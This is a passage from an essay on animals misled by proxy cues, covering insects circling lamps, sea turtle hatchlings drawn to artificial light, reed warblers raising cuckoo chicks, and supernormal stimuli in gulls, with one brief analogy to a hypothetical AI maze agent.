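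To measure the tilt, the researchers glued a tiny frame with three reflective markers to each insect's back and tracked it in a tent two meters across. They recorded 538 flights by yellow underwing moths, atlas moths and two species of dragonfly. They scored the direction of tilt from 1, straight toward the lamp, to −1, straight away from it. Near a lamp, the four groups scored between 0.79 and 0.84, but one of the dragonflies, the common darter, scored only 0.17 in the dark. Yellow underwings banked at a median of 48° near a lamp, compared with 14° under an evenly lit ceiling. All four groups flew mostly at right angles to the direction of the lamp and seldom toward it. Polarized light, which draws mayflies to asphalt, can't explain these flights because none of the lamps was strongly polarized.

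### Moving the light

Fabian and colleagues tested whether lamps attract insects or mislead them about which way is up. They pointed an ultraviolet lamp at a white sheet stretched overhead, so that the sheet glowed like a patch of sky. Attraction should have drawn the insects upward, whereas light from above should not have misled them. The insects flew along underneath without climbing to the lamp or gathering around it. Their paths were a median of 1.21 times as long as the straight line between start and finish, compared with 3.21 times around a bare lamp. When the sheet lay on the ground with the lamp shining down on it, insects that flew over it flipped and crashed.

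A smaller version of the test used a clear tank 20 centimeters on each side. Small insects from 13 families flew up quickly and steadily when ultraviolet light came from above. When it came from below, all except vinegar flies tipped over soon after takeoff and fell to the floor. White LEDs under the tank did not have this effect on flies, so the response seems to depend on short wavelengths, at least in flies.

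Another experiment tested the moon-compass theory. While insects orbited one lamp, the researchers switched it off and switched on a second. An insect using the lamp as a compass should keep it on the same side and therefore keep circling in the same direction. In 37 videos an insect began to orbit the new lamp, and in 25 of those it reversed direction. Most of these insects were butterflies, which fly by day and have less use for a moon compass, so the overall figure is weaker evidence about moths than it looks. But the 37 included 12 moths of the family Noctuidae, and 9 of those reversed direction.

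The researchers also simulated an insect whose push has a fixed direction relative to its body. With the same settings but different starting positions, it orbited, stalled or inverted. They then ran 300 five-second flights with random settings. When the simulated insects tilted their backs toward the lamp, their median distance from it hardly changed over the last three seconds (−0.06 meters per second, not distinguishable from zero). Without the tilt, they moved away at a median of 1.85 meters per second. The tilt is therefore enough to trap an insect, even without finely tuned settings. Simulated insects with a moon compass matched the real ones poorly. Some spiraled inward, but they did not fly consistently at right angles to the lamp.

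These results count strongly against three of the older theories of how insects behave close to a lamp. Insects seldom fly straight at the lamp, as they would if they were trying to escape, and using the light as a compass wouldn't make them flip over above it. Heat can't be the attraction, because LEDs trap vast numbers of insects while giving off almost no infrared. Fabian and colleagues also reject blinding because the flight paths are so regular, but later work still treats it as possible.

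### Exceptions and newer evidence

The reflex doesn't trap every insect. In the laboratory, three oleander hawkmoths made 71 flights without orbiting the lamps or flipping over above them. Vinegar flies were also unaffected. Yet lamps in the wild readily trap oleander hawkmoths, so these moths may sometimes be able to suppress the reflex. Avalon Owens, an entomologist not involved in the research, welcomed it in Scientific American's *Why Insects Are Attracted to Light at Night* but wanted to know how universal the response is among insects.

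Pilcher (2026), in *Moths may not actually be attracted to lights after all, say scientists*, calls this explanation the most compelling one but describes the brightest part of the sky as the moon, whereas Fabian and colleagues mean the sky as a whole. They admit that they don't know why insects tilt toward a lamp but not toward a low moon.

For *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko (2024) released 428 wild moths of 64 species about a meter from a light. Most of the moths got a ten-second pulse of light, meant to imitate a passing car. In the dark, 86% flew straight up, but after a pulse only 37% did on average. Others flew erratically, flew to the light, dived for cover or stayed where they were. The researchers think their results largely support the idea that moths reflexively turn their backs to the light. But many moths flew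 erratically almost at once, without first flying toward the light, which may suggest that it blinded them. That isn't strong evidence against the reflex, since the insects over the lit tank floor also lost control soon after takeoff. The researchers recorded only each moth's first response, not how it held its body, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Fabian and colleagues filmed insects only within a few meters of a lamp. Samuel Fabian told Ravate, in *Flying insects become disorientated and trapped by artificial light*, that the team knows what happens at 1 meter but not at 100. Their paper cites just one experiment that had tracked moths over a long distance. In that experiment, only 2 of 50 moths released 85 meters from a light ended their flight at the light.

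Degen, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding light with harmonic radar*, expected most moths to fly to a streetlight, but only 4% did. They fitted each moth with a tiny antenna and tracked it by radar. They released 95 moths in the middle of six street lamps, each 85 meters away (University of Würzburg, *Light Pollution Disturbs Moths Even in the Dark*, 2024). The earlier count of 2 in 50 probably comes from the same project, so it shouldn't count as separate support. The lamps still made the moths' flights more winding, even outside the lit area. When the moon was not available as a guide, the lamps also acted as a barrier to one group, the lappet moths.

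Moths can also steer away from distant light. In field tests reported in *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* (2025), moths headed for the darkest part of the sky, away from the glow of cities. Indoors, they headed for the darker side of an artificial light gradient and changed direction to match when the researchers reversed it. The insects gathered at a lamp may therefore be mostly ones that happened to pass close by.

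A test of road lights gives this explanation some indirect support. *Reducing the fatal attraction of nocturnal insects using tailored and shielded road lights* (2024) reports that dimming ordinary lamps to a fifth of their brightness did not significantly reduce the number of insects they attracted. Lamps with shields and a narrower beam attracted hardly more insects than unlit lamps. If insects turn their backs to whatever is brightest, a dimmed lamp should trap them just as well as long as it is brighter than the night sky, and a lamp they can't see should not trap them. Simple attraction to light could also explain why shielding helped, but it fits less well with the dimming result.

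### A failure of control

A moth orbiting a lamp would do better to fly on, so this is a case of divergence. Mayflies flew back to black plastic after Kriska and colleagues moved them off it, but Fabian and colleagues saw no such persistence in insects at lamps. Orbiting insects dispersed when the wind gusted, and in 33 of the 70 lamp-switching videos no insect approached the second lamp. The insects show little sign of trying to reach the light, and many crash because of the reflex that normally keeps them upright.

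The reflex itself still works accurately near a lamp, turning the insect's back toward the light almost exactly as it would toward the sky. But brightness is only a proxy for "up", and near a lamp the proxy fails, so the flight that depends on it breaks down. This is closer to the maze agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagine failing to generalize than to the one they imagine navigating skillfully to red objects. Moths at lamps are therefore weak evidence that an animal with little search strength will competently pursue the wrong goal, but they do show that a reflex can cause serious harm without any such pursuit.

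A newer theory would change this verdict. Gollo (2026) argues in *Why are insects attracted to light?* that flying toward light helps insects find mates, because it aligns their flight with gradients of pheromones, the scents that mates give off. In Gollo's simulations, light-directed flight took over the population in more than 90% of runs when the insects' flight had a lot of inertia and slip. If that is right, a lamp exploits a mating strategy, and a moth that flies to one is pursuing a wrong end. So far the theory rests on simulation, and it does not easily explain why insects close to a lamp fly at right angles to it, or why honeybees tip over when the light comes from below. It might better explain how insects approach from farther away.

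### Hatchling turtles

Sea turtles mostly hatch at night and have to reach the water quickly. They have an innate tendency to crawl toward the lower, brighter horizon and away from tall, dark shapes. On a natural beach, the brighter horizon is over the sea and the dark shapes are dunes. On a developed beach, buildings may be brighter than the sea, and hatchlings may crawl toward roads, parking lots and yards. A hatchling makes this crawl only once, so it can't learn from a mistake.

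Pinellas County, on Florida's Gulf coast, is heavily developed and has few natural dunes. McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, examined records of 1,048 loggerhead nests from which hatchlings emerged between 2018 and 2023. At 377 nests (36%), the tracks of at least five hatchlings strayed from the route to the sea. An average of 54% of the hatchlings at these nests went astray. Of all the hatchlings that went astray, 39% still reached the water, and researchers generally presume that the rest died. If nests were all about the same size, roughly 0.36 × 0.54 × 0.61, or 12%, of all the hatchlings went astray and never reached the sea. The true figure may be lower, because tides and people's footprints erase some of the tracks that lead to the water.

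Pinellas County is an extreme case, since across Florida an average of 3% of nests had disoriented hatchlings in 2018. McNally and colleagues did not measure the light at each nest, but the pattern of disorientation suggests that light was the cause. In an average year, hatchlings were disoriented at 49% of nests on the middle of the beach and 29% of those on the upper beach, where dunes can partly hide the lights behind them. In 2022, nests with many disoriented hatchlings clustered in a brightly lit resort area with no bank behind the beach, while clusters of nests with few disoriented hatchlings lay in front of vegetation, banks or seawalls. Hatchlings were also disoriented more often on nights with less moonlight, when artificial lights stand out more.

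Artificial light can both attract turtle hatchlings and make it harder for them to keep to one direction, according to Thums, Whiting and colleagues (2016) in *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*. Tracks on a beach don't always show whether a hatchling was heading for a light or wandering, but the researchers' experiment in the water found clear attraction. They fitted 40 green turtle hatchlings with tiny acoustic transmitters and released them at night from a remote beach in Western Australia. Half swam out in darkness and half with a 400-watt lamp shining from a moored boat. With the lamp on, 88% of the tracks headed toward it. The researchers moved the boat between the two nights, so the hatchlings can't simply have preferred one direction.

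Hatchlings in the sea normally steer by the waves and an internal magnetic compass, so the lamp seems to have overridden cues that were still reliable. In the dark, a strong offshore current affected their direction, but with the lamp on, currents made little or no difference. The hatchlings resemble the mayflies following the black plastic much more than a moth tumbling over a lamp, because they swim well but the light draws them to the wrong place.

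The immediate harm in the water is harder to judge. Hatchlings spent an average of 19.5 minutes in the tracking area with the lamp on and 15.8 minutes in the dark. Fish and sharks hunt near the shore, and hatchlings are most likely to die in their first hour in the sea, so the extra time probably matters, but Thums and colleagues did not count deaths. It is also unclear how such losses affect whole populations. *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems*, a 2022 review, describes artificial light as a threat to all seven species of sea turtle but notes that its long-term effects are hard to measure because turtles can take decades to mature.

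### What street lighting costs moths

Owens and Lewis report that about 30% to 40% of insects that approach street lamps die soon afterward, from collisions, overheating, dehydration or predators. Some moths under mercury lamps don't take evasive action when they hear hunting bats. Moths from cities fly to light less readily than other moths, which may be a result of selection.

Deaths at a lamp are a poor measure of how much lamps reduce a population, because they give little indication of how many moths never go near one. *Street lighting has detrimental impacts on local insect populations* (Boyes, Evans and colleagues, 2021) compared caterpillar numbers in hedgerows and roadside grass in southern England that had been under street lamps for at least five years with those in similar unlit stretches at least 60 meters away. The researchers counted caterpillars because they stay close to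 where they hatched, and because the usual method, catching adult moths in light traps, gives biased results when some sites are already lit. Lit hedgerows had 47% fewer caterpillars, and lit grass had 33% fewer. An earlier experiment with newly installed LEDs had found a smaller effect, a 14% fall in adult moths after five years.

Boyes and colleagues did not assign the lamps at random, so some other difference between the places could have contributed. To limit this, they looked at more than 500 locations online, visited 153, and chose 27 sites where the lit and unlit stretches appeared identical apart from the light. Neither the plants nor the amount of nearby development explained the difference in caterpillars.

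Circling at lamps may not be the main cause of these losses. White LEDs attract about as many moths as sodium lamps do, or slightly fewer, so if deaths at the lamp were the main cause, LEDs should do no more damage. Yet the LED sites had lost more caterpillars, with reductions in hedgerows of 52% under LEDs and 41% under high-pressure sodium lamps. Many of the hedgerow caterpillars also belonged to winter moths whose females mostly can't fly, so the females were not circling lamps. Boyes and colleagues suspect that moths lay fewer eggs in lit places.

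*Severe and widespread reductions in night-time activity of nocturnal moths under modern artificial lighting spectra* (2026) reports that, in tests on 843 moths of 23 species, white LEDs at 10 lux reduced activity by an average of 85%. A moth that stays still all night doesn't feed, mate or lay eggs. Fabusova and colleagues mention one possible explanation, which is that bright light triggers a moth's daytime behavior. If so, light is also a failed proxy for day, and this failure may harm moths more than the one that sends them tumbling around lamps.

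Boyes and colleagues estimate that street lamps directly light only 1.1% of the land in their study region, excluding roads and built-up surfaces, and that this light has probably contributed little to the national decline in moths so far. But their estimate doesn't include the glow that towns cast across the sky, which can reach many kilometers beyond the lamps. The University of Exeter reports that some species in the activity experiment responded to as little as 0.1 lux, about the level of that glow.

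## Birds that raise a cuckoo's chick

Unlike the roads and lamps where insects die, common cuckoos depend on the mistakes of other animals. They are brood parasites, meaning they leave their young for another species, the host, to raise. In Europe the host is often a reed warbler, a small songbird that ends up feeding a chick much heavier than itself.

*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how the cuckoo gets other birds to raise its chick. A female lays about eight eggs in a season. She arrives at a nest in the late afternoon, while the host is still laying its own clutch, removes one egg and lays hers in its place in less than ten seconds. Her egg needs one day less of incubation than the host's, so it hatches first. Within hours the chick, still naked and blind, pushes everything else out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and for two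 weeks after it leaves, by which time it may weigh six times as much as they do.

The pair raise no young of their own from that nest. They also lose much of the season, since their own chicks would have left the nest after only 11 or 12 days. Feeding the cuckoo is divergence because the pair are physically able to do better by abandoning the nest and starting again. Most pairs never face this, since cuckoos lay in about 6% of reed warbler nests across Britain.

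### How warblers decide how much to feed

A parent bird can't directly observe how much food its chicks need. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, found that reed warblers set their feeding rate by the area of open mouth they see and the rate of calling they hear. Together these signals reflect the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone.

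A cuckoo chick shows its hosts only one mouth, yet they feed it about as often as they would feed four chicks of their own. Its size alone does not explain this. Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick as heavy as a cuckoo chick. The warblers accepted these chicks but fed them much less than a cuckoo, at about the rate for one warbler chick.

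The calls were very different, though. A single reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a whole brood about 3.6 times, a blackbird or thrush chick about once, and a cuckoo chick 5.6 times. The researchers therefore put a loudspeaker by the nest and played cuckoo calls whenever the blackbird or thrush chick begged. The warblers then fed it as much as they would a cuckoo. Recordings of a reed warbler brood also increased feeding. To check that the warblers weren't just responding to extra noise, the researchers played calls at nests with ordinary warbler broods. The calls of one warbler chick made no difference to feeding, but those of a cuckoo or a brood increased it.

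Kilner and her colleagues first described the cuckoo chick's call as mimicry of a brood. A year later, they preferred to say that the chick exploits the way its hosts already respond to begging. It makes up for its deficient visual display by calling faster than a real brood would. In *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999* (Sridhar 2017), Kilner said she had wondered whether cuckoo chicks had some special trick, but "they just tap into the existing rules".

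The warblers' behavior is working normally. They use begging as a proxy for the hunger of their own young. The amount of food they bring roughly matches the open mouths and calls in the nest, and it is enough to raise a bird several times their size. In this respect they are more like the mayflies, which steer accurately to the wrong surface, than like a moth that tumbles over a lamp.

The proxy normally works partly because a warbler chick has less to gain by exaggerating than a cuckoo does. In a brood of four, a chick that called like a cuckoo would do all the extra calling but share the extra food with its nestmates. A cuckoo gets all the food, and it has no genetic stake in whether its foster parents live to breed again.

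### The myth of the irresistible chick

Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, tested the popular idea that the cuckoo's huge red mouth is a supernormal stimulus that hosts cannot resist. They reddened the mouths of ordinary nestlings. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave the red-mouthed chicks no more food than the others in the same nest, and reddening the mouths of whole reed warbler broods had no effect either.

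Foster parents work about as hard for a cuckoo chick as for their own young, which also counts against the idea that the chick's display is irresistible. If it were, they should work much harder for the cuckoo. They can do more for a while, as they do when researchers add chicks to a brood. Davies suggests that a cuckoo may not benefit from pushing them further, because they might be unable to keep up the pace for weeks.

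The cuckoo's call also doesn't work on every bird. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played begging calls beside barn swallow nests in northeastern China, where cuckoos seldom use barn swallows as hosts (*Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*). The researchers expected the swallows to bring more food, but both parents made fewer feeding trips during an hour of calls from cuckoos raised by Oriental reed warblers, the usual local host, than during an hour without playback. Calls from a cuckoo that swallows had raised reduced feeding by males only.

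Exaggeration itself probably didn't put the swallows off. Extra calls from swallow chicks had no consistent effect on feeding either, so these parents may pay little attention to a loudspeaker when deciding whether to bring more food. The cuckoo recordings were also somewhat quieter than the swallow recordings, and all the calls from a swallow-raised cuckoo came from one 20-day-old bird recorded on a phone. The experiment does show that a signal that works on one host can fail on another. But Tian and colleagues cite an earlier study in which common cuckoo calls increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, an American species that common cuckoos don't parasitize, so the call exploits something that many songbirds share, though not all.

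### Why hosts accept cuckoo eggs

A pair could avoid all this by throwing out the cuckoo's egg, and many hosts do reject odd eggs. Birds that nest in holes or feed their chicks seeds are unsuitable hosts for cuckoos, and they seldom reject odd eggs, which suggests that rejection evolved as a defense against cuckoos. Even so, plenty of hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own. Dunnocks, for example, lay plain turquoise eggs but will incubate a brown, speckled cuckoo egg among them.

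Biologists have argued for decades over whether such cases reflect evolutionary lag or an equilibrium in which rejecting would harm the hosts more than it helps them. The harm can be considerable, and Davies and two colleagues estimated it for reed warblers faced with a cuckoo egg that closely resembles their own.

A normal warbler clutch has four eggs. After a cuckoo's visit, the nest holds three warbler eggs and one cuckoo egg. A warbler that tries to remove the cuckoo egg picks the wrong one 30% of the time, so the cuckoo hatches and the pair raise no young of their own. The other 70% of the time it succeeds but breaks an average of half an egg of its own, leaving 2.5. On average, it therefore keeps 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. The researchers assumed that the same bird would also make mistakes in 30% of nests with no cuckoo egg. It loses 1.2 eggs with each such mistake, so in those nests it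 keeps an average of (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 2.8), or about 3.6 eggs.

| What the host does | Nest with a cuckoo egg | Nest without one |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every egg | 0 | 4 |
| Rejects eggs that look odd | 1.75 | 3.6 |

If cuckoos lay in a proportion p of nests, a bird that accepts every egg has an average of 4(1 − p) of its own eggs survive, and a bird that rejects has an average of 1.75p + 3.6(1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 19%. When parasitism is rarer than that, warblers do better to accept, even though accepting a cuckoo egg means losing the whole brood.

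Reed warblers behave roughly as this calculation predicts, though nobody knows how they judge the risk. On the fenland where Davies worked, cuckoos used 22% of nests in 1985 and 9% in 1986, and the warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs. When the researchers placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest to make the risk appear higher, the warblers rejected 56% of them. At Wicken Fen, parasitism then fell to between 2% and 6% by the mid-1990s, and rejection of badly matched eggs fell from 75% of nests to 25%. That is too fast for genetic change, so individual warblers were probably adjusting to the local risk.

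*Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution* extends the equilibrium argument to a related host, the great reed warbler. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995) report that these warblers rejected 61.5% of cuckoo eggs in central Japan. About 94% of the warblers could reject an egg that looked very different from their own, so most of the birds that accepted a cuckoo egg had already evolved the ability to reject eggs.

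The females that accepted foreign eggs seemed to lack experience. Acceptance was more common in the middle of the season, when more of the females were young. Lotem and colleagues also varied how much females saw of their own eggs. In one group, they replaced every egg with a brown-painted one on the morning it appeared. In another, the female laid normally and they replaced only one egg, on the fifth morning. This and a second experiment indicated that hosts learn what their eggs look like from the eggs in their nest. Young females' clutches also varied more, so a young female that threw out the odd egg would be more likely to throw out one of her own. The researchers conclude that she does better to tolerate odd eggs while she learns.

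Later evidence on the role of age is mixed. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* found that naïve hosts accept foreign eggs and that older hosts discriminate better. But Grim (2011) writes in *Ejecting chick cheats* that first-year breeders of many host species often reject foreign eggs, and that most studies have found no effect of a female's age.

The best evidence for lag comes from North America. Brown-headed cowbirds, which are also brood parasites, spread across the continent over two centuries as people cleared forests for farmland. Grassland and scrub birds had lived with cowbirds for a long time, but many forest birds met them only recently. Davies reports that the old hosts reject cowbird eggs more strongly than the new ones, even after allowing for how much harm a cowbird chick does. Among the old hosts, the species that suffer most also reject most, but the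 new hosts show no such relationship. Lag predicts this difference, and it is hard to see why an equilibrium would produce it.

Davies concludes that both explanations probably hold in nature, and the evidence supports this. When a cuckoo's egg closely matches a reed warbler's own, accepting it looks like a good rule that sometimes has a terrible result. A forest bird incubating a cowbird egg is more likely to be following a rule that used to be harmless. Dunnocks are harder to place. Cuckoos parasitize them about as often as they parasitize hosts that have evolved to reject cuckoo eggs, which suggests evolutionary lag, but this alone doesn't show that rejection would benefit a dunnock.

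### Why learning may fail with chicks

It is still odd that a reed warbler that can spot a slightly wrong egg will feed a chick that looks nothing like its own. In 1993 Lotem proposed an explanation, which Davies calls ingenious, based on what a young bird would learn from its first brood.

A bird that learns what its eggs look like from its first clutch takes a small risk. If a cuckoo has laid in the nest, the clutch still contains the bird's own eggs, so the bird learns to accept both kinds. It will fail to reject cuckoo eggs in later years, but it won't reject its own. Learning to recognize chicks this way would be much riskier. A young cuckoo is alone in the nest, so a bird whose first brood was a cuckoo would learn that its chicks look like cuckoos and would then reject all its own chicks.

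In a simplified example with invented numbers, a bird has three broods in its life, and each has a 20% chance of being a cuckoo. A brood of its own counts as 1 and a cuckoo as 0. A bird that correctly rejects a cuckoo chick saves half a brood, because it has time to nest again but starts late.

A bird that accepts every chick raises its own young in 80% of its broods, for a lifetime total of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

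Now take a bird that accepts its first brood and learns from it. In 80% of cases the first brood is its own, worth 1. Each of the two later broods then adds an average of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from raising its own young and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from rejecting cuckoos, or 0.9 altogether. In the other 20% of cases the first brood is a cuckoo, and the bird raises no young of its own for the rest of its life. Its expected total is

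0.8 × [1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.1)] = 2.24

The bird gains 0.16 of a brood on average by rejecting cuckoos but loses 0.32 by mistaking its own chicks for intruders. Learning therefore leaves it worse off by 0.16 of a brood.

Under these assumptions, changing the parasitism rate wouldn't make learning beneficial. Let q be the chance of a cuckoo, n the number of later broods and s the share of a brood that a correct rejection saves. Learning gains n × q × (1 − q) × s, since the bird has to raise its own chicks first and meet a cuckoo later. It loses n × q × (1 − q), since the harm occurs when the bird raises a cuckoo first and has its own chicks later. The loss is larger whenever s is less than 1, and the bird breaks even only if rejecting the cuckoo saves the entire brood.

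With eggs, the same numbers favor learning. A bird with a cuckoo egg in its first clutch still loses that brood, but afterward it does as well as a bird that accepts everything, with 1.6 from its two later broods. The learner's expected total becomes 2.24 + (0.2 × 1.6) = 2.56, which beats 2.4. (This leaves out the cost of throwing out its own eggs by mistake, which can reverse the result where cuckoos are rare.)

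Lotem's argument also predicts that hosts will be more likely to recognize chicks when the parasite grows up beside their own, because their first brood would then nearly always include some of their own chicks to learn from. The pattern among parasites fits this prediction. Young *Vidua* finches share the nest with their hosts' chicks and have closely matching mouth markings, as expected if hosts reject chicks that look different from their own. Common cuckoo chicks, which grow up alone, don't resemble their hosts' chicks.

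### Hosts that do reject chicks

Superb fairy-wrens in Australia sometimes reject a cuckoo chick that they find alone in the nest, which no host should do if Lotem's argument were the whole explanation. In *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003) found that the wrens abandoned 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and all nests with a lone shining bronze-cuckoo chick, but never abandoned a brood of their own. Kilner told Sridhar that the discovery had been "a complete shock".

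Some related Australasian birds called gerygones pick up the live cuckoo chick in their beaks and drop it out of the nest. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* reports on 15 fan-tailed gerygone nests in New Caledonia in which a shining bronze-cuckoo hatched. The parents ejected all 15 cuckoos within 24 hours of hatching, and the researchers never saw them eject a chick of their own.

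Reed warblers have a cruder defense, which is to desert the chick. In a Czech population, they did this to 15.8% of 57 cuckoo chicks, when the chick was on average between 14 and 15 days old. Grim (2006), in *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, investigated why. The warblers might be exhausted, they might desert because the nest has only one chick, or they might feed a nest for only a limited time.

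Grim swapped warbler broods of different ages between nests, so that some parents had to feed chicks for several days longer than usual and others for less time. Some nests held four chicks and others one. Among the broods that needed extra time, parents deserted 3 of the 13 with four chicks and 3 of the 14 with one. They deserted none of the 78 broods that needed normal or shorter care, so how long they had been feeding mattered. Exhaustion seemed not to be the cause, because exhausted parents should have deserted four chicks more often than one. Parents also didn't seem to object to a lone chick, since they would then have deserted single chicks even when the timing was normal.

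A time limit on care works against cuckoos because they need longer in the nest than warbler chicks do. Reed warbler chicks always left normal nests within 13 days, while a cuckoo probably can't leave before day 16 or 17, because until then its feet are too weak to grip the reeds. A warbler that quits after two weeks doesn't need to know what its own chicks look like, so it avoids Lotem's problem of learning to recognize the wrong chick. But the defense is unreliable, since most of the Czech warblers kept feeding. Even a pair that deserts has already given about a third of the care a cuckoo needs.

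Grim (2011) goes further, concluding that Lotem's argument doesn't explain why chick rejection is uncommon. The argument covers only birds that have to learn what a chick looks like. It doesn't rule out rejection based on, for example, an inherited preference for the right begging call or a limit on how long parents care for a chick. The objection is sound, but the arithmetic still shows why one form of learning would be disastrous.

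*The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds* (Grim, 2006) offers another explanation. Hosts that are good at rejecting cuckoo eggs seldom encounter cuckoo chicks, so there is little selection for rejecting chicks. Chick rejection should therefore appear mainly in hosts that fail to reject the eggs. Fairy-wrens and gerygones fit this prediction, since fairy-wrens' defenses fail to stop bronze-cuckoos at the egg stage and gerygones accept the dark cuckoo eggs laid in their dim, domed nests. If this explanation is right, reed warblers fail to recognize cuckoo chicks partly because they are good at rejecting cuckoo eggs.

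Nobody yet knows how rare chick rejection is. Grim (2007), in *Equal rights for chick brood parasites*, counted 54 host species of the common cuckoo that researchers had tested with foreign eggs, but only five tested with chicks. Many studies also stopped before the chicks were old enough to leave the nest, so they would have missed a desertion after two weeks. Kilner told Sridhar that it was still unclear why reed warblers don't reject cuckoo chicks when some Australian hosts do.

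### An opponent that evolves

Cuckoos have evolved to exploit gaps in their hosts' defenses, whereas asphalt resembles water only by accident. Experiments with model eggs showed that reed warblers are more likely to reject an egg that appears at dawn, before they have started laying, or after they have seen a cuckoo at the nest. Cuckoos avoid all three by laying in the afternoon, during the host's laying period, and within seconds. Female cuckoos also have a call that may imitate a sparrowhawk. In *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) played this call to Oriental reed warblers, and the birds left their nests more often than when they heard male cuckoos or doves.

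Individual female cuckoos tend to specialize in one host species, and their eggs match that host's to varying degrees. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports that hosts reject 60% to 100% of foreign eggs where the cuckoo's eggs match theirs best, and 0% to 40% where the match is poorer. Dunnocks don't reject foreign eggs, and the cuckoos that use them haven't evolved eggs that match theirs in color.

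A defense against cuckoos can lose its value because cuckoos can evolve in response. A defense against roads would not lose its value this way, since asphalt would not change if mayflies evolved to test a surface before laying their eggs. When fairy-wrens began to reject cuckoo chicks, Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos evolved chicks that resemble fairy-wren chicks, according to *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield’s Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010). This may be why fairy-wrens abandon fewer than half of these chicks but every chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which only occasionally lays in their nests.

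Some cuckoos adjust their begging calls within a single lifetime. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes how a newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo begs like a fairy-wren chick, but gradually comes to sound like a young thornbill if researchers move it to a buff-rumped thornbill's nest. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* found, however, that young cuckoos raised by their main host sounded like that host, while those raised by a secondary host generally did not.

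A parasite can even change which rule is best for its host. Great spotted cuckoo chicks grow up alongside the chicks of their magpie hosts, so a magpie that accepts the parasite may still raise some young. Davies cites experimental evidence that these cuckoos destroy the broods of magpies that reject their eggs. Accepting may then be the better choice, but only because of the cuckoo's retaliation. Retaliation would hardly work on reed warblers, which lose their whole brood anyway if they accept a common cuckoo.

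But cuckoos depend on their hosts, which can limit the damage. In a model that Davies describes, the hosts begin with no defense and the cuckoos multiply. Rejection then spreads among the hosts, so the cuckoos decline. Once cuckoos are rare enough, rejection does a host more harm than good, and it stops spreading. The two species can settle into a lasting balance in which some hosts reject and others accept. A few pairs then keep losing whole broods indefinitely, but not because of evolutionary lag. A road has no such feedback, because it attracts mayflies just as strongly however many have died there.

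The warbler's loss is so complete because of optimization in the cuckoo's lineage, through selection over many generations. The warbler's own search strength has little to do with it. The warbler learns its eggs and adjusts to danger, which is more than a mayfly can do, but there is no sign that it compares possible futures before bringing the next caterpillar. A newly hatched cuckoo doesn't plan either. An animal can therefore be harmed by strong optimization without doing any itself, if another species gains by exploiting the cues it relies on.

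Selection on the cuckoo can't overcome every defense, though. Grim argues that cuckoos in reed warbler nests already grow as fast as their hosts can feed them, so they can't evolve to leave before the warblers' two-week limit on feeding. Where cuckoos are present, warblers that desert on time should leave more descendants than those that keep feeding, and the limit does no harm at a normal nest. If the limit spread through the population, cuckoos might eventually be unable to use reed warblers as hosts. Grim suspects that cuckoos started using the Czech warblers only recently. If so, the pairs that still feed a cuckoo to the end would be a case of evolutionary lag.

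## Exaggerated stimuli and preferences with no upper limit

A newly hatched gull may peck more often at a striped red knitting needle than at a model of its parent's head, and male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles. These are better examples of supernormal stimuli than the cuckoo's gape, which probably is not one, since reddening a chick's mouth did not bring it more food.

Neither animal's ancestors ever met such an object, so selection had no chance to prevent the mistake. Suppose the eggs in a species' nests have always been between 4 and 5 centimeters long. One bird likes 5-centimeter eggs best and loses interest in longer ones, while another always prefers the longer egg. As with insects that seek water and insects that seek polarized light, selection can't favor either bird while both make the same choices. Their choices would differ only if they came across a longer egg,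 such as one of 8 centimeters. *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* (Enquist, Arak and colleagues, 2002) applies the same reasoning to signals. If nothing around an animal has a certain appearance, how the animal would respond to it doesn't affect its fitness, so mutations can change that response freely.

This explains why a response can keep rising beyond the familiar range, but not why it would rise rather than fall. The experiments suggest that some exaggerations strengthen responses, though less reliably than popular accounts imply.

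### Gull chicks and the red rod

Young herring gulls peck at the red patch on their parent's yellow beak, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1947 the biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard gull heads with beak patches of various colors. Other scientists often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red.

*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that in the original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched head more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures to allow for this. According to Machteld (2013), a former student of Carel ten Cate, Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Ten Cate compared the data with Tinbergen's publications and found that the later accounts increasingly misdescribed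 the experiment's timing, method and result. A Nature news report, quoted by Talpa in *The red spot*, compares the study to an anecdote that grew a little more legendary with each retelling.

Ten Cate and his students repeated the experiment with replicas of the models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, the chicks lost interest in it more than in the others, and it was not the favorite. When they showed every model equally often, the chicks pecked most at red. So Tinbergen had guessed his mistake correctly, although he never ran the experiment he later described.

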